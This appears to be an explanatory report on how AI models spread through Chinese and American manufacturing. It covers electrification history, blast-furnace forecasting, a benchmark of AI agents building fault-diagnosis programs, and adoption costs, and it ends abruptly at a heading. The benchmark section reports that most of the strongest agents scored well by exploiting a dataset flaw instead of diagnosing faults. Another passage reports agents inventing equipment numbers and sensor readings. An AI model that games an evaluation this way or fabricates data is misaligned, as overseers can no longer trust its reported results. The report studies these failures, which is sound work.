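# How AI models spread through manufacturing in China and the United States

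## What industrial AI models are and how technologies spread between factories

Industrial AI is the use of machine-learning models in making physical goods, for example to control a furnace, inspect a weld, schedule a production line or predict when a pump will fail. China and the United States develop most of the world's leading AI models but are applying them in different areas. Chinese policymakers are steering AI towards factories, most explicitly in the AI Plus Manufacturing plan, which eight government bodies published in January 2026. American firms report using AI mostly in sales, strategy and IT, and least in production.

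Some of this difference follows from manufacturing's larger share of China's economy. A sector's value added is the value of everything it produces minus the goods and services it uses up in production, according to Our World in Data, which follows the World Bank's definition. Manufacturing made up 24.9 percent of China's GDP in 2024 and 10.7 percent of American GDP in 2021, the latest US year listed, according to World Bank figures in Factshot's *How large is the manufacturing sector?*. China also produces about 28 percent of the world's manufacturing value added and the United States about 17 percent, according to World Bank data reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). If AI raised manufacturing value added by a tenth in each country and changed nothing else, Chinese GDP would rise by about 2.5 percent and American GDP by about 1.1 percent.

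### Two forecasts

Whether the difference in emphasis will lead to a lasting difference in results is disputed. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, Luong (2026) argues that it will. Leading American laboratories have concentrated their money on frontier models, the most capable of their day, while Chinese developers mostly release their models openly and cheaply, and the Chinese state pushes for rapid deployment. Luong sees two feedback loops in this. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract users, whose adaptations speed up the next round of improvement. In the physical loop, factories and robots running the models generate data about real production, which developers use to improve the models. Better models bring in more factories, so an early lead would widen with use. China has the largest industrial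 base, so it can generate the most production data, and American controls on the export of advanced chips do little to slow this second loop.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because of a chip shortage. This matters for forecasting because, if the shortage is the reason, the strategy could change when the shortage eases.

The rival claim is that manufacturers in both countries will follow the same path, though not necessarily at the same time, because factories everywhere have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, however enthusiastic their government is. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, does not go that far, but it gives two reasons to doubt the first forecast. First, surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, so it is unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion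 (the spread of a technology across its users). Second, a growing number of American companies run Chinese models, so the two countries rely on some of the same technology.

If the first forecast is right, the gap in production uses of AI, and in the productivity that comes from them, should persist or grow. If the second is right, the gap should close as the slower country copies the faster one. Both forecasts are consistent with a Chinese lead now, so knowing who is ahead today isn't enough to tell which is right.

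### Models and factories

Engineers train or adapt a domain-specific model for a single industry or production task. A steelworks might train one on years of temperature, pressure and gas readings from its blast furnace, then use it to recommend the next adjustment to the heat. A general-purpose model, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen or DeepSeek, can be used for many tasks. A maintenance technician can ask it to explain a machine's fault code or draft a repair plan, but its answer won't reflect that machine's history unless someone supplies it.

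The other distinction is who holds the model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers of open-weight models publish these weights, so a chemical company can download Qwen and run it on a server inside the plant, where the company's recipes stay private. With a closed model, the company has to send its questions through the developer's interface. Luong points out that most models described as open are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data.

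Open weights also make it easier to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data from one task or industry. A textile mill could take a general-purpose model that recognises everyday objects and make it domain-specific by training it on photographs of flawed cloth from its own looms. Because general models can be adapted in this way, the contrast between Chinese industrial models and American general ones is less sharp than it sounds.

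Which AI models are useful depends partly on the type of factory. Process manufacturing, such as steel, cement and chemicals, runs in continuous flows or batches. Operators manage it by adjusting temperatures, pressures and mixtures, and a better setting improves every tonne that follows. Discrete manufacturing assembles parts into countable items such as cars, phones and machines. It involves many separate operations, so a useful model may detect bad solder joints or guide a robot's arm, and a new product can change the task altogether.

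### How electric motors changed the factory

Economists define a general-purpose technology as one with wide scope for improvement, many different uses, and strong links to other inventions that make it more valuable. Electricity is the standard example. If AI is another, the term covers more than general-purpose models, and a narrow model for a cement kiln is as much a part of the technology as a chatbot is. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* suggests that the view of AI as a technology like electricity is perhaps the most influential one in China, while American debate centres on artificial general intelligence, a system that would outperform human experts in almost every field. The essay adds that China's central government has not committed to any single view.

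The economic historian Paul David first drew the comparison at length around 1990 to explain why productivity was still growing slowly when computers were already widespread. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that a general-purpose technology needs new buildings, skills, habits and forms of organisation, and that putting these in place usually takes decades. Meanwhile the effort uses up resources and some experiments fail, so measured productivity may even fall before it rises, a pattern now called the productivity J-curve.

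*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what had to change in the factory of the 1880s. One steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were working. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

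Manufacturers first used electricity only to replace the engine. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, used a single motor to drive 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. Next came "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of machines. "Unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor, finally eliminated the shafts, and most of the benefit came from the changes this made possible. David and Wright (2003) describe these changes in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to brace heavy equipment overhead. Managers could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them and rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

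All this took about forty years. Electric motors supplied well under 0.5 percent of the mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s and about 5 percent in 1899. Their share passed half around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929. Part of the delay was due to expensive electricity. Prices fell substantially only after the middle of the 1910s, as large regional power stations replaced small plants. But David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth tearing out for a better layout. Unit drive spread when the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new factories.

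The Taftville mill also shows that the share of firms using a technology is a poor guide to how intensively they use it. A survey in 1895 would have counted the mill as a user of electricity, just as a later survey would have counted a factory designed around individual motors. But David found that the surge in productivity went with the spread of motors on individual machines. Surveys of AI use have the same problem. A manufacturer whose sales staff write emails with a chatbot and one that lets a model adjust its kiln would both say they use AI. In one 2024 survey that CSIS cites, more Chinese than American organisations were using generative AI, but the Americans were slightly ahead in implementing it fully.

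### What the gains were, and what caused them

Two measures of productivity give different accounts of those forty years. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It goes up when people work more effectively, and also when their employer simply buys them more machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs together, so extra machinery raises it only if output grows by more than the machinery's own contribution. In its simplest form the calculation is:

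TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how much the two measures can differ. Between 1909 and 1919, output grew by about 3.5 percent a year, hours by 2.3 percent and capital by 5.5 percent, so output per hour rose by more than 1 percent a year. If we take capital's share as one third, a round number for illustration, TFP grew by only about 0.1 percent a year. Output per hour rose largely because factories had much more equipment. In the next decade, output grew by 5.1 percent a year although hours fell slightly and capital barely grew, and the same calculation gives TFP growth of about 5 percent a year. David and Wright's estimates of TFP growth for the two decades are 0.2 and 5.3 percent a year.

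Electricity does not fully explain that jump. TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industrial groups, as one would expect from a technology that every industry could use. But mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had new reasons to choose workers carefully, keep them and organise their time well. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and these changes in the labour market. The economist Richard Langlois suggests that the decade's gains might owe more to American institutions that tolerated the destruction of old businesses than to electrification or the car, in a passage from his 2023 history of the American corporation reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023). On either account, a country could install the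 same machines and gain less productivity from them.

### Did other countries follow the same path?

Britain and Japan provide a rough test of the two forecasts, because both electrified their factories later than the United States or with borrowed technology. The table gives annual TFP growth in manufacturing, from estimates David and Wright assembled.

| Country | Before the surge | During the surge | After the surge |
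|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

Britain and Japan quickly caught up with the United States in factory electrification. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan had already passed the United States by 1930. Small motors let its many small weaving and match-making workshops, which had never used steam power, mechanise for the first time. Latecomers could adopt a mature technology and avoid the pioneers' mistakes.

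The gains did not converge in the same way. British TFP growth roughly tripled but still fell far short of the American rate. David and Wright suggest this was because American firms had longer experience of coping with high wages, and American high schools produced recruits who could easily learn new routines. The Japanese figures are less certain, since older estimates show slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after.

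So the history favours the same-path forecast on whether factories adopt a technology, though their gains from it could still diverge. The history may also make catching up look easier than it would be with industrial AI. A Japanese mill owner could buy a motor, and any visiting engineer could see the advantages of a good factory layout. If the advantage in industrial AI lies in production data that Chinese firms keep to themselves, as Luong's argument implies, American manufacturers would find it harder to copy.

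David's account of the computer gives some support to the Chinese emphasis on specialised models for particular industries. In the 1980s, cheap personal computers and general-purpose software packages displaced much of the market for systems built around particular tasks, including the control of manufacturing operations. Office workers gained better-looking documents and more flexible tools, but the organisation of work changed very little, and because the general tools were so widely available, there seemed to be less need for specialised ones. David declined to call this a mistake, since nobody had the figures to show that the alternative would have been better. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a manufacturer could not turn a word processor into a furnace controller, but can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a specialised one if the plant has suitable data and people who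 know how to use it.

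## How a domain-specific model is built and run in a factory

Factories use five main kinds of AI model, which differ in what they take in, what they produce and where they tend to fail.

| Kind | Input | Output | Common point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Photographs, video or thermal images | Type and position of a defect | A flaw, product or lighting absent from the training images |
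| Forecasting and control | Sensor readings over time | A future value, or a new machine setting | A faulty sensor, or conditions outside the plant's past range |
| Scheduling | Orders, machine status, processing times | A timed sequence of jobs | A missing rule or an out-of-date record, so that staff can't carry out the plan |
| Language assistants and agents | Manuals, work orders, databases, questions | Answers, documents, or commands to other software | Invented facts and miscounts |
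| Robot control | Camera images, joint positions, an instruction | Movements of an arm or gripper | An unfamiliar object, or a small error on contact |

Visual inspection models learn from images in which experts have marked the flaws. Nanjing Steel, a steelmaker in eastern China, uses one to find cracks that magnetic powder makes visible in steel parts. According to 周 and 王 (2026), in *大模型“进”高炉，老行当“炼”出新精彩*, a report from the *Nanjing Daily*, it identifies defects with 98.5 percent accuracy and has a false-alarm rate below 2 percent. Even at these rates, staff can have many false alarms to check. If 1 percent of parts were cracked and 2 percent of sound parts set off an alarm, then in a batch of 10,000 the model would catch about 98 of the 100 cracked parts and also flag 198 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

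Forecasting models predict future events or estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly. On one hot-rolling line at Baowu, the world's largest steel company, a slab goes through 20 operations with more than 300 parameters before it becomes thin plate. Engineers need about five days to work out the settings for each new product, according to the project page *BaoWu Steel Group*, so a model that predicts how far the steel will widen could spare them some trial and error. At the chemical company Yuntianhua, a model estimates the thickness and viscosity of the slag inside a coal gasifier, according to a companion page, *Yuntianhua Group*. Other models predict how long a bearing or an engine will last.

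Scheduling models have to be fast, because a plan is useless once the situation has changed. Xiangtan Steel in Hunan province uses one to manage the ladles that carry its molten steel. After a last-minute change in production, the model generates a plan for the next 30 minutes within one minute, according to Huawei, the Chinese technology company that supplied it. Software can check such a plan before anyone acts on it, but only against the rules and machine states that someone has recorded.

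Language models let engineers question their data without writing code. Tao (2026) reported in *Firms unveil large models, agents at WMC in Hefei* that a chip passes through some 1,500 process steps, and that engineers using a model from the Hefei company Zetatech can ask how the temperature in a given period affected a batch's yield. But a model can also give a fluent answer that is not based on any data. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examined the failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps using other software) on a test of equipment maintenance, and found that many had invented equipment numbers, miscounted events or made up sensor readings. It proposed leaving counting and look-ups to a database that records how the equipment fits together.

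A robot control model turns camera images and an instruction, such as to insert a plug, into a stream of small movements. Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so errors can build up, and being a millimetre out can jam the part. Text and photographs are plentiful online, but recordings of robots doing factory work are not. This is presumably one reason why the AI Plus Manufacturing plan, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), calls for training grounds for humanoid robots. (MIIT is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the issuing bodies.)

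### Building a forecast for a blast furnace

A blast furnace turns iron ore into liquid iron. Workers load ore and coke at the top and blow hot air and powdered coal in near the bottom. They want the iron to come out at a steady temperature, because a furnace that runs too cold can clog and one that runs too hot wastes fuel. But the core is hotter than 2,000°C and nobody can see inside it. Operators may wait hours to find out whether an adjustment has worked, and a furnace that goes badly wrong can take days to recover, according to Huawei's *Baowu's Innovative Production*. It describes the model that Huawei and Baowu have developed since 2024 for Baowu's main subsidiary, Baosteel.

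*Research Progress on Development and Application of Digital Blast Furnace Ironmaking Technology* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical steps more fully. The paper comes from Northeastern University in Shenyang, whose system runs on furnaces at dozens of Chinese companies. The system collects more than 1,000 variables covering the raw materials, the operators' settings, the state of the furnace, and the iron and slag it produces. Some of the data come from thermocouples and cameras around the furnace, and some from production reports.

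These records need a lot of cleaning. Some values are missing, some are typing errors, and the instruments report at different intervals. The Shenyang team finds suspicious entries by comparing them with the plant's operating rules and the normal statistical range. It then places the less frequent measurements on the timeline of the more frequent ones and fills the gaps by interpolation. But interpolating between two laboratory results uses the later one, which operators would not have had at the time, so a model tested on such data can look more accurate than it will be in the plant.

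Engineers also have to account for delays, because coal injected now affects the iron that comes out hours later. *Process metallurgy and data-driven prediction and feedback of blast furnace heat indicators* used 171 variables and 9,223 sets of readings, and found that variables adjusted for these delays were important to the forecast. Chu and colleagues complain that many published models omit the delays.

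Labelling data for a forecast takes almost no work. If the model has to predict the iron's temperature two hours ahead, the label is the temperature the plant measures two hours later. Labelling images takes more work. Baogang, a steelmaker in Inner Mongolia, has built a model for a converter, the vessel in which oxygen turns liquid iron into steel. Operators judge the process partly by the look of the flame, a skill that takes three to five years to learn and that they find hard to put into words. Veteran workers therefore labelled images of the flame frame by frame, according to 蔡 (2026), *内蒙古首个AI炼钢项目在包钢投用 实现从人工研判向数据算法自主管控转型*, in the *Inner Mongolia Daily*.

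With the data ready, engineers can train a model from scratch or start from an existing one. Until recently they usually fitted a separate model to each series of measurements. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) traces the move to large models pretrained on many different series, which can forecast a new one with little or no further training. Baosteel's engineers started from Pangu, Huawei's family of large models, adapted it to ironmaking and then fine-tuned it for individual furnaces. Engineers can fine-tune a model by adjusting only a small share of its weights, which reduces the risk that it memorises a small dataset. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) applied this technique to records of business processes.

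Huawei gives no comparison between Pangu and a smaller model trained only on the furnace's records, so it is unclear how much the large base model contributes. The Shenyang team uses a pool of conventional machine-learning methods instead of a large base model, and combines the methods differently for each variable.

### Adding physics

A model trained only on past records can confuse cause and effect. Operators inject more coal when the furnace is cooling, so high coal injection often coincides with low temperature, and the model could treat coal as the cause of the cooling. It might still forecast well as long as operators behaved as usual, but its advice would be dangerous.

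Engineers reduce this risk by building what metallurgists already know into the model. The Shenyang system includes balances of carbon, oxygen and heat, so the amounts entering the furnace must match the amounts that leave it or stay inside. Nanjing Steel also pairs exact calculation with a probabilistic model. Chu and colleagues cite a hybrid slag model that was more reliable in testing than one built from data alone.

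The software turns a forecast into advice by comparing several possible actions. Coal injection is the preferred way to correct sudden swings in heat, according to *Predictive control of blast furnace temperature in steelmaking* (2025), so the model has to predict the temperature at different injection rates. In an invented example, the target is 1,500°C, and the model forecasts 1,480°C at the present rate, 1,498°C with slightly more coal and 1,515°C with much more. The software would recommend the small increase. Many models predict the iron's silicon content instead, because it is a good indicator of heat and measuring the temperature of molten iron is dangerous.

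Hard limits then rule out some of the options. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026) applies such limits to cement kilns, which bake limestone and other minerals into lumps called clinker. The model looks for settings that produce less nitrogen oxide, and the software discards any that would disturb the flow of clinker or push its free lime, a measure of quality, outside 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Only 21 of 3,959 trials failed these checks. The recommended settings were also 98 percent similar to the plant's past operating conditions. This is reassuring about safety, but it means the model mostly picks the best of past practice and is unlikely to find something new.

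### Advice or automatic control

Baosteel's model forecasts furnace temperature two hours ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy, up from 70 percent in early 2024, according to Antai College of Economics and Management's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Takes Root in China's Steel Sector* (2026). Nanjing Steel reports the same figure for its own two-hour forecasts. Accuracy in this field often means a hit rate, the share of forecasts within a chosen tolerance, but neither figure comes with the tolerance. Forecasting to within 20 degrees is much easier than to within five. Furnaces also change slowly, so predicting that the temperature will stay the same may score quite well. A better measure would be how much the model improves on that simple forecast, especially when the furnace is about to go wrong.

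A more demanding test is to run the model beside the operators, who see its advice but keep control. When the Shenyang team installed its system on one large furnace, the company compared the next five months with the previous six. The furnace used 11 kilograms less coke per tonne of iron, and the temperature and silicon content were on target more often. There was no comparison furnace, so some of the gain may have come from better ore or other changes.

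The last step is closed-loop control, in which the software changes a setting, measures the result and corrects itself. In 2025, Chu and colleagues considered it unrealistic to rely entirely on closed-loop control for a blast furnace, and recommended that people make the decisions, using the models' output as advice. A year later, Antai College reported that all four furnaces at Baosteel's Shanghai base would soon be under "full AI control".

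The disagreement may be partly about what "closed loop" means. Huawei also calls the Baosteel system a closed loop, but describes a model that suggests operations, checks the results in production and retrains on the new data. An operator could approve every change in such a loop. Similarly, Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) calls Baogang's converter a "fully closed-loop" system, while 蔡 describes software that adjusts the oxygen lance and also displays data to help the operators. *钢铁上市公司AI透视*, a review of listed steel companies by the Chinese trade publication TMTPost, concludes that the industry's AI appears more often in company reports than on production lines.

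Baosteel's model is also less novel than Antai College suggests by calling it the world's first of its kind. Chu and colleagues describe a system at the South Korean steelmaker POSCO that predicts five variables, including iron temperature, and adjusts the furnace automatically. JFE in Japan collects data from about 10,000 points in a furnace, forecasts its condition 8 to 12 hours ahead and uses the forecasts for closed-loop control.

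### How large and small models work together

A steelworks uses many models rather than one giant one. Nanjing Steel has developed more than 300, for tasks from inspection to maintenance. Xu reported in *China's Baowu Launches Self-Developed AI Tool for Steel Industry* that Baowu arranges its models in three tiers: a foundation model at the bottom, a steel industry model built on it, and models for particular uses at the top. The AI Plus Manufacturing plan promotes the same arrangement nationally, with large models for whole industries and small ones for niche tasks.

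Engineers use large models for specialized factory tasks in several ways. They can fine-tune a large model to do a narrow job. They can also make a large language model the coordinator. When a manager asks why output fell, for example, the language model calls a small forecasting model and a database to find out. Or they can use a large model to write a small one, then run only the small one in production. In one recent test, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, designed a program to track the wear of a milling cutter. The program needed one ordinary processor, 256 megabytes of memory and about a tenth of a second per cut.

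A model's size matters because many factory models have to run close to the machine, an arrangement called edge deployment. Conveyor belts at Xiangtan's ironworks move at two metres per second. If a camera sent its images to a distant data centre and the answer took half a second, the belt would move a metre in that time. A broken belt forces the blast furnace to stop, so the warning system has to keep working when the internet connection fails.

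A two-hour furnace forecast could tolerate that half-second easily. Even so, a plant has reasons to keep the model on site, since its data may be secret and the furnace keeps running when the network fails. For the fastest adjustments, factories often use no AI at all. A conventional controller calculates its output from the error *e*, the difference between the target and the measured value:

output = *K*ₚ × *e* + *K*ᵢ × (the sum of *e* over time)

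The first term reacts to the present error and the second removes an error that persists. Engineers choose the constants *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ for each loop. Researchers are still improving such controllers for cement kilns. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026), for example, tuned them on a simulator. An AI model can change the controllers' targets every few minutes or hours, and the controllers keep working if the model fails.

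### European and American counterparts

Bharat Forge Kilsta, a Swedish company that makes parts for heavy vehicles, has a simpler furnace with some of the same problems. Steel bars travel through about 25 metres of heating zones, where electric coils warm them before forging. Operators control the power to the coils, and when something interrupts production, they switch the furnace to a warm-holding mode, then speed the bars up again and send them to the shear. *Smart Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system to automate this control.

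The plant scraps steel when the bars' temperature varies too much, which happens mainly during warm-holding or restarts after a stoppage. So the model is most useful in these unusual conditions, for which it has the fewest examples. A year of smooth production would add millions of readings but little information about restarts. In other respects the job is easier than at Baosteel, because the steel is solid, it moves along a known path, and electric power takes effect much faster than coal.

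Chu and colleagues' survey describes a closer American parallel, a blast furnace system developed by a North American steelmaker. The steelmaker used much the same method as in Shanghai or Shenyang, with seven steps that ran from deciding what to model and collecting the data, through training and a run on live data, to monitored deployment and regular updates. The system predicts the furnace's behaviour and sets the fuel consumption target in real time, which helps to keep the silicon content steady.

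The survey finds a bigger difference in what companies want from the technology. Chinese steelmakers concentrate on cutting costs and detecting trouble early, while foreign ones focus more on energy efficiency and unmanned operation. Chu and colleagues attribute this partly to raw materials. Most Chinese mills rely on imported ore and fuel of lower and more varied quality, so their furnaces are less stable. Chinese mills also started later than foreign ones, and their monitoring equipment is less accurate and wears out sooner. If this explanation is right, China's interest in industrial AI comes partly from problems that some foreign plants have less of.

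### Why a model fails in the next plant

Baogang's engineers had found that general systems from outside worked poorly with the complicated ore from the local Bayan Obo mine. They began with their oldest converter, which also had the most complex raw materials, because they believed a model that worked there would work on all the others. This is still unproven, since the model only went into service on the first converter in mid-2026.

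Equipment causes similar trouble. Two furnaces of the same design can have different linings, wear and sensor positions, so the same reading may mean different things. The physical model in *Dynamical Simulation Model of the Pyro-Process in Cement Clinker Production* (2025) starts from chemistry and heat transfer, but engineers still have to tune its parameters for each kiln. According to Chu and colleagues, theoretical blast furnace models from Japan, South Korea, France and Germany produced worse results in Chinese mills than abroad.

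Failures are the hardest thing for a model to learn because plants try to prevent them. A factory may have billions of readings from healthy pumps but records of only three pumps that broke, and those three may have broken in different ways. Researchers often get around the shortage of failure data by deliberately damaging bearings in a laboratory, but this gives them data from only a handful of bearings.

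Published accuracy figures can be misleading when researchers cut one bearing's recording into hundreds of pieces and put some in the training set and others in the test set, because a model can then score well by recognising the bearing rather than the damage. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) had an AI agent rebuild three published methods that reported accuracies of 99.7 to 99.9 percent on one set of bearings. When they held back whole bearings for the test, accuracy fell to between 58 and 67 percent. All three methods mistook inner-ring damage on the unseen bearing for outer-ring damage. Chen and colleagues could not obtain the original split between training and test data, so some of the drop may come from differences in the set-up.

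A model can score well even on unseen machines by exploiting a flaw in the data. The researchers who collected one dataset on air-handling units in buildings introduced faults in every unit on the same schedule, so the time of day was enough to predict the faults. Most of the strongest agents in Chen and colleagues' test used this shortcut. When Chen's team shifted each unit's clock at random, scores of up to 86 out of 100 fell to about 18 or less.

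Fine-tuning helps when a company has similar machines and good data from each, as at Baosteel, which extended its model across four furnaces at one site. Moving a model between companies is harder, so having the most factories may not give a country the best industrial models. Luong's physical loop depends on data from one plant improving the model in another, and a thousand plants that keep private, incompatible records would give less of an advantage than one would expect from their number.

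### Will general-purpose models replace the specialists?

The AI Plus Manufacturing plan calls for three to five general-purpose large models to be in deep use in manufacturing by 2027, and also for specialised models covering every industry. Whether the specialised models are worth building depends on what a strong general-purpose model can do once it has the plant's data.

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, in September and October 2026. They gave AI agents 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries, engines, wind turbines and a simulated chemical plant. For each task an agent had two hours to build a program that would diagnose faults or predict wear, and the researchers then ran the program on machines or operating conditions that the agent had never seen. They scored it against the average error of two simple models:

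score = 100 × (1 − the program's error ÷ the simple models' error)

A score of 50 means the program halved the error. Programs that failed to run or did worse than the simple models scored zero.

| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 |
| Automated search over standard models, at best | 18.7 |
| Gemma 4, small enough to run on site | 16.5 |
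| Qwen3.6, small enough to run on site | 14.3 |
| Fine-tuned time-series foundation models | 11.2 to 12.5 |

The general-purpose agents also beat most of the specialists' published methods. Astra rebuilt 20 of these methods from their papers, in 30 versions, and only six versions did better than its own design for the same task. The Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek scored close to Astra, so neither country had a large advantage in this kind of work.

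The poor results of the time-series foundation models raise doubts about the approach behind Pangu at Baosteel, in which engineers pretrain one model and fine-tune it for each furnace. In other tests, which *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* cites, such models can outperform models trained from scratch on a single dataset. The results may differ because extending a series of numbers is a different task from recognising a fault in an unfamiliar machine. Chen and colleagues also used the same fine-tuning procedure for every dataset, and say that adjusting it for each one might have raised the scores.

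The agents, though, built specialised models. Astra used a neural network in only 6 of its 58 designs, and most of the designs combined several simpler methods chosen for the particular machine. To find out where Astra's advantage came from, the researchers summarised its designs in plain-text plans of a few hundred words and gave them to Luna, a smaller model from the same developer. Luna's score rose from 31.0 to 36.8. When Astra had to follow Luna's plans, its score dropped from 44.2 to 31.5. But when the two models wrote their plans before seeing any data, whose plan an agent followed made little difference to its score. Astra was better mainly because it learned more from the plant's data, and general engineering knowledge gave it only a small lead.

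So the general-purpose model replaced the engineer who designs the specialist model, at least for diagnosis and prediction. This may be harder in process manufacturing. On the simulated chemical plant, three of the five published methods clearly beat Astra, accounting for half of the specialists' six wins. That is one dataset, and each method ran only once, but it is the closest of the four comparisons to a steelworks or cement plant.

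None of these tasks involved running a machine. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a review from October, concludes that agents remain limited in process decisions and control, where conditions keep changing, each stage depends on the physical result of the one before, and mistakes are costly. Agents are further along in design work, but still limited. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) tested eight general-purpose models on 47 engineering tasks that required repeatedly improving a design using feedback from industrial simulators. The tasks were difficult for all eight, though the best, GPT-5.4, is older than the models Chen and colleagues tested.

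Reliability is another obstacle. Nearly one in ten of Astra's programs performed worse than the simple models, and a plant would need to run its own test on unseen machines to identify them. The agents also had labelled examples from similar equipment, which a factory with a new type of machine would lack.

Many plants also can't use the four strongest agents, because these run on models too large for a plant's own computers and the plants don't allow their data to leave the site. The small models that could run on site did much worse, and better instructions didn't help. Qwen3.6 produced a working program in 57 percent of its attempts without a plan but in only 32 percent with one of Astra's plans, usually because it ran out of time. A manufacturer willing to share its data with an outside model can therefore have specialised models built quickly, without waiting for a supplier to develop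 one for its industry. In both China and the United States, a manufacturer that keeps its data on site still depends on its own engineers or a specialist supplier.

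## When a model pays for itself in a plant

However quickly an AI agent can build a model, the plant must also pay for cameras or sensors, software that connects the model to its machines, trained staff, and someone to fix the system when its accuracy drops. Many of these costs are similar whether the plant makes one million parts a year or ten million, so whether the model pays for itself depends heavily on volume.

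### The calculation

In simplified form, a model is worth adopting if:

the sum, over years *t* = 1 to *L*, of (*V* × *s* − *R*) ÷ (1 + *d*)ᵗ > *C* + *X*

- *V* is the annual volume, meaning the number of parts or tonnes the model handles in a year.
- *s* is the saving per unit in labour, scrap, fuel or repairs.
- *R* is the yearly running cost, including computing, maintenance and retraining.
- *d* is the discount rate, the return the company could earn on its money elsewhere.
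- *L* is the number of years the system stays in use.
- *C* is the initial cost of data, integration with the machines, and training.
- *X* is the profit on output lost while the plant changes over.

If the yearly figures stay constant, a single multiplier converts them to present value. Over five years at a discount rate of 10 percent, the multiplier is 3.79, so a saving of $1 a year is worth $3.79 today.

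### One inspection model in four plants

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an inspection model saves six seconds of labour and one cent of scrap per part. It costs $400,000 to set up ($150,000 for data, $100,000 for training and $150,000 for integration) and $50,000 a year to run. During the changeover, the plant also loses profit equal to half a cent for each part it makes in a year. Labour costs the employer $40 an hour in the United States and $10 in China, so the model saves 7.7 cents per part in the American plants and 2.7 cents in the Chinese ones. The large plants make 12 million parts a year and the small ones 1.2 million.

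| Plant (illustrative) | Yearly saving after running cost | Value over five years | Initial cost and lost output | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, American | $870,000 | $3.30m | $0.46m | $2.84m |
| Large, Chinese | $270,000 | $1.02m | $0.46m | $0.56m |
| Small, American | $42,000 | $0.16m | $0.41m | −$0.25m |
| Small, Chinese | −$18,000 | −$0.07m | $0.41m | −$0.47m |

The model pays for itself only in the two large plants. Because of the difference in wages, an American plant breaks even at about 2.1 million parts a year and a Chinese plant at about 6.1 million, so a plant making 4 million would adopt the model in Ohio but not in Zhejiang. In the small Chinese plant, the model costs more to run than it saves, so it would lose money even if a government grant paid for the whole installation.

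Engineers also cost less in China, which the example does not account for. If setting up and running the system cost half as much there, the Chinese plant would break even at about 3.1 million parts. These costs would have to be about a third of the American level for both plants to break even at the same volume.

### Where the method comes from

Earlier studies had mostly asked which jobs AI might be able to do. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked which visual tasks it could do more cheaply than workers. They identified 414 such tasks in American businesses, such as checking products at the end of an assembly line, and surveyed people familiar with them to find out how accurate a worker has to be. Then they estimated what an equally accurate system would cost over its lifetime:

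cost = *E* + *D* + *G* + the sum, over years *t* = 0 to *L* − 1, of [(*M* + *K* × *D*ᵣ) ÷ (1 + *d*)ᵗ + (*U* + *K* × *G*ᵣ) ÷ ((1 + *d*) × (1 + *m*))ᵗ]

Here *E* is the initial engineering cost, *D* the cost of data and *G* the cost of computing for the first round of training. *M* is the yearly cost of maintenance and *U* the yearly cost of computing to run the model. Engineers retrain the model *K* times a year, and each retraining costs *D*ᵣ for data and *G*ᵣ for computing. The study set the discount rate *d* at 5 percent and the lifetime *L* at five years. It also assumed that computing, the only cost in the formula that falls over time, gets 22 percent cheaper each year (*m*).

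In a case study of a single project, engineering was the largest fixed expense, at $1.765 million to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, or about $2.9 million over five years. A company recovers the money only above the minimum viable scale, the study's term for the volume at which the system and the workers cost the same.

At these prices, American businesses would find it worthwhile to automate visual tasks that account for 23 percent of the wages and benefits they pay for such work. Even a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. So most of the 23 percent must be in a few very large companies. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, the share would rise to 88 percent.

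### How costs have changed since

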